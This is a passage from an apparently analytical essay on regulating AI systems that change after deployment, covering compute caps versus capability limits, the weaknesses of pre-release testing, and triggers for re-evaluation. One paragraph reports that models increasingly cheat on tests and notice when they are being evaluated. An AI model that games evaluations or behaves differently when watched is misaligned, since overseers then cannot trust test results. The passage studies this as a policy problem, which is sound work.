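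They also discuss two objections. The first is that the underlying model still sets the limit, since most of the impressive systems use models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap improvements let more people do something dangerous, even if the limit stays where it is. The second is that rules for systems, companies and clouds are premature and would create a costly patchwork. They concede that some of the proposals may prove unworkable, and recommend studying them before oversight of models visibly fails.

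Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues reach a similar position in their work on testing. They group changes to weights with memory features and learning from context, and want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour develops with experience. This favours limits on capability or conduct, which apply equally whether a dangerous skill comes from a KV cache, an adapter or a text file.

Scher and colleagues give the best argument against capability limits, even though they would prefer to restrict training according to what the finished system can do. They write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They settle for a limit on the number of operations used in training, and note that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps because these prevent disputes over interpretation. A 1974 treaty, for example, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

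Testing a finished model is easier than predicting its abilities, but still unreliable. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, says that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when someone is evaluating them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, by proof and by experiment, that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update, which is a further obstacle to testing a model that keeps changing.

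*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, offers some evidence on the other side. It estimates how often a new model will misbehave by running it in simulated everyday use. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed substantially, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. A method like this could make conduct limits more practical in cases A and D, where each session starts from the model that the company tested. In case E, it would have to predict what future clients will put in their contracts.

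A bright line could also determine when somebody has to repeat the capability tests. The Oxford AIGI essay suggests re-evaluating a model whenever it moves too far from its tested state. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to the harm it causes, so a better trigger might be an event an inspector can verify, such as a missed reset or a saved memory that reaches a second client.
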